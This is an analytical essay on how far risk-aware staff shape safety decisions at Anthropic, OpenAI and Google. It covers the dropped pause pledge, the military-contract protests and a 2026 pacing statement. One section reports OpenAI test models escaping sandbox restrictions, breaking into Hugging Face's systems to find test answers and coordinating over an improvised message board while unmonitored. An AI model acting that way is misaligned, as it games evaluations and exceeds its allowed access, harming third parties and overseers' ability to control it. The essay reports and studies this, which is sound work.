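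Growth can weaken the influence of worried employees even if none of them leave. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 36 of the first 40 employees joined because they feared AI, and that 1,000 of today's 5,000 did. Anthropic would have many more worried employees, and it would suffer badly if they all left together. But in a typical team of ten, two people would share the worry instead of nine, so an employee who objected to an engineering choice would get much less support from teammates.

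Anthropic may also find it harder to recruit such people. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If this opinion spreads through the community that supplied the early staff, its most worried members will stop applying. This would resemble evaporative cooling, except that the worried people would never have joined.

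Employees also have far more money at stake. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell towards $1 trillion. Some staff have promised to give away much of their wealth. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had done, and he agreed. A pledge weakens greed as a motive, but someone who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want the price to rise.

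### Releasing the best models

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a huge market. Nearly all of its few employees must have understood the reasons for the delay, but there is no sign that they had to persuade the leaders.

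Several people who talked to Amodei in those years thought the restraint was a policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer known as Gwern recalled coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for safety research, but release only the second-best and wait for others to move first. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who has written a long critique of the company, reports that Nishad Singh had the same impression. Singh was an executive at the crypto exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic. Samin says Anthropic's leaders also gave this assurance to people they were trying to hire.

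In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Later releases have routinely done the same. When a critic asked some employees what had happened to the earlier policy, they said it had never been an explicit commitment and had perhaps described the company's priorities for a while. They agreed that the difference was odd, and the conversation moved to other topics.

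Anthropic has never published such a promise, and people can mistake a plan for a commitment, especially when they are deciding whether to invest. But several people drew the same conclusion from separate conversations, so if they misunderstood, it wasn't just one listener's mistake. The releases before Claude 3 don't help much in settling whether Anthropic had promised not to lead. Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's best model, but that could be because Anthropic had a policy of staying second or because it hadn't caught up yet.

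Amodei now argues that leading is part of the safety strategy. He wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and other labs have to match it. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, he said he had repeatedly learned that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. Risk-aware employees can accept this argument and remain as worried about AI as before, and many seem to have done so. One employee who joined in 2021 has publicly defended the view that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

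By November 2022, Anthropic was pursuing uses such as automated customer support so that it could earn revenue, raise money, train bigger models and do more research. Vendrov didn't see how the research would scale to more powerful systems, but he respected his colleagues and "swallowed" his doubts. He was only one junior employee, and others may have objected more forcefully in private. Still, staff chosen for their fear of AI did not visibly revolt as Anthropic went from holding back its first model to selling some of the most capable models in the world.

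### The promise to stop training

In earlier versions of its RSP, as Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises them, Anthropic pledged not to continue training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3, in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of regulation.

The argument for dropping the commitment is that if Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its place at the frontier while its rivals went on training, possibly with weaker safeguards. It would then have less money for safety research and less influence over everyone else. On this reasoning, a duty to pause helps only if it applies to the whole industry.

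Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, publicly defended the revision. One critic read him as conceding that AI companies are unacceptably likely to make the wrong decision if left to decide for themselves. Another participant in the debate replied that version 3 was an attempt to deal with that problem. Under the new policy, Anthropic would disclose more about its systems' risks, set out the protections that the whole industry would need, and invite outside evaluators to judge its safety arguments in public. Laws could later require some of these practices.

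Critics replied that disclosure leaves the decision with Anthropic, which can still release a model even if an evaluator publicly reports that it is dangerous. They also doubted that Anthropic would accept any protection that delayed a new model by months. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the change as a move away from the company's founding safety-first identity.

The company's reasons are also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the original pledge. Anthropic already had rivals, and AI regulation was already weak, when it first published the RSP in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would harm the business, so withdrawing it because of that harm removes the protection just as it might have begun to matter. Samin had argued earlier that Anthropic was gradually weakening the policy without openly acknowledging it, for instance by removing a commitment to plan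 for pauses.

Dropping the commitment also made it harder for staff to argue for a pause. An employee who thought the safeguards inadequate could previously point to the company's own rule and ask why training was continuing. Under version 3, the employee has to argue that a pause would be wise, and can expect to be told that a pause by one company would achieve little.

### What staff did about it

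Outsiders can't tell how widely Anthropic consulted its employees before making this change. There is no public sign of a staff petition against version 3, or of anyone resigning over it in the weeks after its release.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned earlier that February and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* described the letter as expressing deep concern about "something" without making clear what. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, written under the name mrinank, Sharma said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. He may have had version 3 in mind, but his public statements are not enough to show that he objected to it. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a much clearer protest.

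The lack of open opposition could mean that most employees agreed with the change. After years of talks about competition with China and the importance of staying at the frontier, many would have found the case for flexibility familiar. Others may have disagreed but expected to lose the argument, as Vendrov had.

Anthropic's staff also found it difficult to make a credible threat to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could point to jobs waiting at Microsoft. An employee who thinks Anthropic too reckless has no obviously safer frontier lab to join, so moving to a rival would make little sense as a protest about safety. Leaving the industry means giving up the influence they joined to have. The approaching share listing also made leaving more expensive.

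Staff members' silence is weak evidence that they consented. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and changed this practice only after the public criticism of OpenAI's agreements in 2024. The former employee who talked to The Post about acquiring power did so anonymously for fear of retaliation.

### Written conditions for quitting

Samin asked Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The aim was to prevent each small concession from seeming acceptable by comparison with the last. The employee who joined in 2021 had already done something similar and has made some of the conditions public. They include:

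- a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it
- the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.

Some of the employee's conditions are tied to specific events, while others depend on the employee's judgement. The employee also wrote that they would not count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

The new RSP did not clearly meet either condition. Anthropic changed the policy through a procedure the policy allowed, rather than breaking it, and the trust still existed. But one commenter asked what use the condition was if the company could rewrite the rule whenever following it became too burdensome. The commenter couldn't see what would violate the RSP in spirit if removing its central promise didn't, except the employee deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world. An employee who can make that judgement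 doesn't need a separate condition about the RSP.

The condition about the trust has a similar gap. An outside researcher argued that the trust formally controlled board appointments but that Anthropic's leaders had much influence over them in practice. If so, the trust could become powerless without anyone abolishing it. Conditions like these protect an employee against a sudden betrayal better than against gradual change. They would work better if they named a specific act, such as training a model above a stated capability without a stated safeguard, even if the current policy allowed it.

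Some people who discussed Samin's critique thought he had exaggerated the danger of deliberate deception. One argued that a conspiracy would be very difficult to run at Anthropic because it is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders would make biased judgements or that less committed employees would make bad decisions without enough supervision. The point about conspiracy is a reasonable argument for having risk-aware staff, because leaders who expect to be caught are less likely to lie. But such staff give much less protection against a mistaken belief that they share with the leaders.

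### Amodei's list of costly decisions

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was still different from other labs. Mowshowitz (2026) covers them and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. He criticised RSP version 3 and a weaker framework with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. He also objected to a public remark that "you can't do safety from second place", a draft bill that would override parts of state law, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed misconfiguration for incidents of Claude hacking outsiders, an account it later withdrew.

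Amodei regarded the first four as ordinary business. He defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a commercial cost, and argued that they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases the company had to do these things for other legitimate reasons.

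For most of the decisions on Amodei's list, there is no evidence that staff forced them. The first is Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. He says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. Its policy staff presumably did much of the work, but nobody has reported that they had to overcome resistance from him. Employees at all the major AI companies spoke out for an earlier California bill, SB 1047, while Anthropic lobbied to narrow it and publicly supported the result. Some employees may therefore have wanted stronger regulation than their leaders did, but there is little sign that this changed Anthropic's position.

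Staff had a clearer part in the biological safeguards, which make Claude refuse some dangerous requests. Amodei says Anthropic adopted strong ones after trials of whether its models could help people make bioweapons gave worrying results, and after it blocked possible attempts at misuse. Employees run these trials and build the safeguards. Sharma listed developing protections against AI-assisted bioterrorism and getting them into use among the achievements in his farewell letter. Without these people, Anthropic's leaders would have had less reason to worry and no safeguard ready to deploy. This is probably the best example on the list of staff making a lab safer, although the people involved were largely safety staff and the leaders appear to have wanted the safeguards too.

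Anthropic's detailed safety reports also depend on staff to run the tests and write up the results. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* was his own act. In it, he wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", but had felt like all that was possible until the dangers became undeniable. His support for chip export limits and his refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies fit a belief The Post found was common throughout Anthropic. Staff seem to have shared his views on both policies, and may have learned them from him.

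The delay to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, is harder to classify. Employees must have measured those abilities, but no public account describes an argument over what to do about them. Axios also pointed out that such decisions may not have reduced Anthropic's revenue overall. Claude's app became the most popular in US app stores after the Pentagon dispute, which was also on the list. The last item, a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, fits the founders' own promises to give away 80% of their wealth, so it can be explained without pressure from staff.

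A less worried workforce might have made some of these decisions harder to carry out, and Amodei might have been slower to take costly steps that he expected staff to resent. But he presents the whole list as the result of a strategy that Anthropic has followed for years. By the counterfactual test, most of the credit belongs to the company's risk-aware founders. An engineer who took a job there would be one more worried person at a company whose chief executive already agrees with much of what they would say.

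In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) thinks a list of sacrifices can't answer the main objection. Anthropic's leaders justify building dangerous technology by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that made it necessary.

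### Fears about the unreleased models

By November 2026, some of Anthropic's employees seemed to agree less closely with its leaders than before. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep them inside the labs, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

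The sources were anonymous and came from inside and outside both companies, so the article doesn't show how many Anthropic employees wanted a halt or whether they worked on capabilities. It does show that at least some employees still shared the concern after the growth in staff and the share listing.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. That delay is closer to the old pledge than anything on Amodei's list, because it held up training itself. If pretraining researchers or security staff demanded it against executives' wishes, it would be strong evidence that risk-aware employees can make a lab's decisions safer. Anthropic hasn't said who proposed the delay or how long it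 lasted.

On the day of the share listing, Amodei promised to pace training and release, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and under human control. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is broader than the one the company dropped in February, but it contains no threshold, so employees who think a model is too dangerous to train would have to persuade Amodei that he isn't confident enough.

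## Staff objections to military AI at Google and OpenAI, 2018–2026

Employees of AI companies have objected to military work several times since 2018, so similar complaints from different years can be compared. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped end a Pentagon contract. In 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's new terms, and both companies signed agreements anyway. The staff's influence is easier to judge in these cases than at Anthropic, because many employees openly wanted something their leaders did not.

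### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had won a contract for it in September 2017, working through another company to conceal its role. Most staff outside the cloud division didn't know about the contract until February 2018, and journalists made it public in March. By May, nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work, according to Gizmodo (2018). The petition later passed 4,000 signatures, or about 5% of full-time staff, and nearly a dozen people resigned.

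Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that nine respected software engineers in the cloud division refused to work on an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Without such features, Google might have struggled to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the air gap, while another said the engineers had reduced its scope.

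The air gap wasn't very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the job to other engineers. The nine's skills therefore gave them little leverage. Their refusal seems to have mattered mainly because it influenced colleagues. Like-minded staff celebrated the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the boycott was a catalyst for the larger protests over Maven.

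On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. Google would keep working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019. Within a week, Google also published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". In the same document, it said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. This met only part of the petitioners' demands, which were an immediate end to Maven and no future military work.

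Even so, Maven is better evidence of staff influence than anything in the earlier cases except the letter that brought back Altman. Greene had made government contracts central to her strategy. She told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, which she later admitted was wrong, and Google expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. There is no sign that executives meant to give up the contract before employees objected. Google also faced outside pressure, including a letter against the contract signed by more than 700 academics, but its own staff were refusing work and resigning.

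The protest changed Google's decision but didn't stop the military project. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Staff who persuade one company to refuse a job can't prevent its competitors from accepting it.

### The end of Google's pledge

By 2021 Google was bidding for another large military cloud contract. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 and had not fully supported the protesters' agenda. He suggested that the managers were now better prepared to face their workers (Fortune, 2021). Google won a share of the $9 billion contract.

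Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed a namesake, Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven. She said the company had learned from the protests to crack down on internal communication. It closed its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise.

In February 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a Google post, *Responsible AI*, by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google would now judge whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh"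 the risks, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the deleted promises. When the news agency AFP asked about the deletion, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The pledge lasted more than six and a half years and may have prevented some projects that nobody outside Google heard about. But executives could withdraw it at any time, just as Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the RSP.

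### The Pentagon's demands

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters. By February 2026 it wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

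Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might eventually become critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He also objected to AI surveillance that the law would permit. American law allows the government to buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life much faster than a person could. A promise to keep uses "lawful" would therefore permit much of what Amodei wanted to prevent.

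The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies. On 27 February, the day after Amodei refused, the Pentagon announced the designation, and the administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

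### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees at its competitors began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out. The organisers had no connection to any AI company. They checked that signatories were current employees but let them stay anonymous, and about half did.

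The Decoder counted about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI on the open letter early on. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, published after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, put the total at nearly a thousand.

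The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Each company had a reason to accept the terms if it expected its competitor to accept them. The signatories meant the letter to counter this by showing people at each company where those at the other stood. But the Pentagon was negotiating with executives, and Google's executives couldn't learn from a list of employees what OpenAI's executives would do.

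More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. In March he joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in signing, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the designation. Few people in the industry have more technical standing than Dean, so Google's protesters had an unusually powerful sympathiser.

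### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Within hours of Anthropic's designation, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) show that the contract let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards covered this gap. The models would run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon couldn't install them on a weapon, and OpenAI would run its own safety filters and have security-cleared staff involved. The company also said that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen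 its terms.

Some OpenAI researchers were unconvinced. Leo Gao, who worked on aligning models with human values, accused the company of "window dressing", Fortune (2026) reported. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Not all the insiders who commented agreed. Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* quotes one who defended the contract, saying it would quite likely give stronger guarantees than Anthropic had ever had. Since OpenAI had published only extracts, some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them.

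On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording for its Pentagon contract. The wording prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially purchased data, and required a separate agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could use OpenAI's models. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the new surveillance terms a significant improvement but pointed out that they did not address autonomous weapons. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly not signed the revision by the next morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

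Staff probably deserve some credit for this change. Fortune thought some of Altman's public messages that weekend were meant to calm his employees. But customers were protesting at the same time, and many seem to have switched to Claude, so the timing doesn't show which group worried Altman more.

The change may also have been easy for the Pentagon to accept. OpenAI said officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But Nolan cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Anthropic's request for similar guarantees was one of the main reasons its talks had failed. If so, OpenAI got within three days guarantees similar to those the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and may have been keener to keep its next supplier.

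The revision didn't satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who announced on 7 March that she had resigned from OpenAI, where she had worked on robotics since 2024. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got", as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*. She also said her decision was "about principle, not people" and that she respected Altman. OpenAI responded that she had managed hardware and operations and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Her departure is therefore weak evidence about how much leverage model builders have, and there is no public sign that it changed the agreement.

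### Google's agreement

On April 27, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents eventually signed it, along with senior DeepMind researchers. According to The Next Web, the signatories argued that Google couldn't monitor its models on the Pentagon's air-gapped classified networks, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard against misuse. Eight years earlier, the Group of Nine had refused to build an air gap for this kind of customer.

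Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It also contains a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this statement doesn't bind the Pentagon. Bullock read the agreement as requiring Google even to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He and another expert thought the terms looked weaker than OpenAI's, although both companies have kept much of their contracts secret.

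Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful". The next day, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, told staff in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. A week later, the protest letter had about a thousand signatures. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced the negotiations or the signing.

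### Why 2018 went differently

Part of the answer is that Google's leaders faced much less opposition in 2026 than in 2018. A thousand signatures is about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce of nearly 200,000, whereas the 2018 signatories made up about 5% of Google's full-time staff. The two workforce figures cover slightly different groups, but that doesn't explain a tenfold difference. Public accounts of the 2026 protest also don't describe engineers refusing assigned work, as the Group of Nine did in 2018. OpenAI's staff had also been far more united over Altman's firing in 2023.

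The size of the contracts explains little. Google expected Maven to bring in up to $250 million a year, while the Pentagon agreements of 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. Both sums were small for Google at the time. Executives probably cared more about the larger contracts that might follow, but they also hoped for larger contracts in 2018, when JEDI was on offer.

Laura Nolan thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that automation had made internal opposition harder. This is a plausible reason for an ordinary software engineer to keep quiet, but it fits frontier researchers less well, since labs were still competing for them with huge stock packages. Anthropic was also an obvious place for them to go, because it had just refused the terms they objected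 to. A large group of Google's researchers could have tested how much leverage their scarcity gave them by threatening to move there together, but nobody has reported such a threat.

Government coercion made refusal much riskier. In 2018 the Pentagon replaced Google with other suppliers, and there is no public record that it threatened the company. By April 2026, Google's executives had seen what happened to Anthropic and could argue that refusing the Pentagon's language would create serious legal and business risks. But fear of the government can't fully explain the terms Google accepted. The Pentagon had already agreed to stronger wording on surveillance with OpenAI, which had asked it to offer the same terms to every lab. Google's leaders could have insisted on that wording without going nearly as far as Anthropic did.

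Google's leaders may simply not have wanted to give way in 2026. But they liked defence contracts in 2018 too, so that attitude doesn't explain why they gave way then. The strength of feeling among employees surprised them in 2018. Tyler Breisacher, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Bloomberg that managers had not seemed to expect such a controversy. By 2026, Google's leaders had removed the pledge that protesters could have quoted against them, built up a large military business and made it harder for staff to organise.

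Leaders' views explain the differences between companies in 2026 better than staff pressure does. All three labs faced the same basic demand. Anthropic refused it despite direct threats. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits but accepted more ambiguous language, part of which it tightened after criticism. Google accepted the loosest terms of the three, even though hundreds of employees, including some senior ones, had asked it not to. Staff objections may have improved OpenAI's contract, but they did not determine which companies signed.

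### From military contracts to catastrophic risk

People can object to military work without worrying that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many who signed the Maven petition probably opposed helping with drone strikes, whatever they thought about the long-term future of AI. An employee who wants to delay a new model because it might escape human control has to persuade colleagues of something less familiar. Staff may therefore find it harder to gather 4,000 signatures for such a delay than they did for leaving Maven.

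The delay would also cost the company more. Google could drop Maven and keep selling its other products, whereas a lab that stops training its next flagship model puts its whole business at risk. Employees who own shares would bear some of that cost. For both reasons, the 2018 success probably overstates what staff could achieve when the issue is catastrophic risk.

The staff's failures in 2026 might understate how much influence they can have on safety decisions. The government was pushing hard for fewer restrictions, and a lab that wants to test a model for another month won't necessarily face that kind of pressure. Staff who ask for more testing may also get help from executives who are worried themselves.

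Objections to military AI overlap with safety concerns. Amodei's claim that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons is the kind of safety judgement that risk-aware engineers routinely make. The anonymous DeepMind researcher worried less about current models, which are too slow and too large to run on a drone, than about the precedent of giving the Pentagon general-purpose AI with few limits. Companies that get used to doing so may find it very hard to tighten the terms once the models become much more capable.

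But a company that takes a stand on one of these subjects may not do so on the other. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders gave up government contracts rather than let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That month, they also dropped the company's commitment to pause training.

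## The Pacing the Frontier statement and the training pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their training five months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. That summer, more than a thousand employees of AI companies also signed a public statement about slowing AI development. It is hard to credit these employees with the pauses, because both companies endorsed the statement, several of their leaders signed it, and OpenAI had started restricting its own research at least a week before the statement appeared.

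### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the restriction and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing.

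OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and described how the company's own choices had contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses in public products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also hadn't run the monitors that read models' chains of thought on the test. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

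Risk-aware engineers are supposed to improve this kind of everyday choice. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed a model reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. OpenAI admitted that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and said it was still reviewing how it had handled them. A more worried team might have pushed the warning further up the company, but it would also have needed someone with the authority to stop the tests.

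### One request to Washington

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that companies and countries were under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field down. Their one request was that the US government support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

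The signatories did not ask their employers to stop or slow anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Some went further in personal comments they added. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's Pentagon contract, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

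akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the first day's list. It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's signatories alone were equal to about a fifth of its workforce in June. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and the number from OpenAI later rose to 394.

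Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. About half had signed anonymously on the February letter about the Pentagon's terms, in which Google and OpenAI staff asked their own leaders to refuse something. Signing by name probably felt safer this time, because many of the industry's most senior people had signed. Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed, as did Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, from OpenAI. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Several of these people run the research that makes models more capable, so support for the statement extended beyond safety staff.

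### What a petition signed by executives can show

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement within hours. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

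The leaders had also asked for much the same thing before their staff did. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The next week, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. Employees who signed in July were therefore supporting their leaders' public position, and their signatures don't show whether they would have opposed those leaders over a decision to continue training.

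Staff may have influenced the leaders earlier, in the arguments that led to the June statements, but the petition came too late to be evidence of that. The petition may also help staff in later disputes. An employee who wants a slower training schedule can now point to the chief scientist's signature, much as Anthropic's employees could once point to the RSP. But the signature gives them less leverage, because the statement contains no commitments.

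Schulman gave a better reason for signing. He hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people at each lab would know that their counterparts elsewhere were worried too, and that this was widely understood. That could make it easier for companies to negotiate. This is a real benefit, although it would help leaders do what they say they want rather than restrain them.

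Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories who ran the labs: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also reported suspicions that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors, and that the economist Christian Catalini had asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signatories had partly answered Sinofsky in advance by saying that a company acting alone would lose ground. But OpenAI had already stopped some of its research without waiting for anyone else. One lab could evidently pause briefly despite the competition, even if a long pause would put it far behind.

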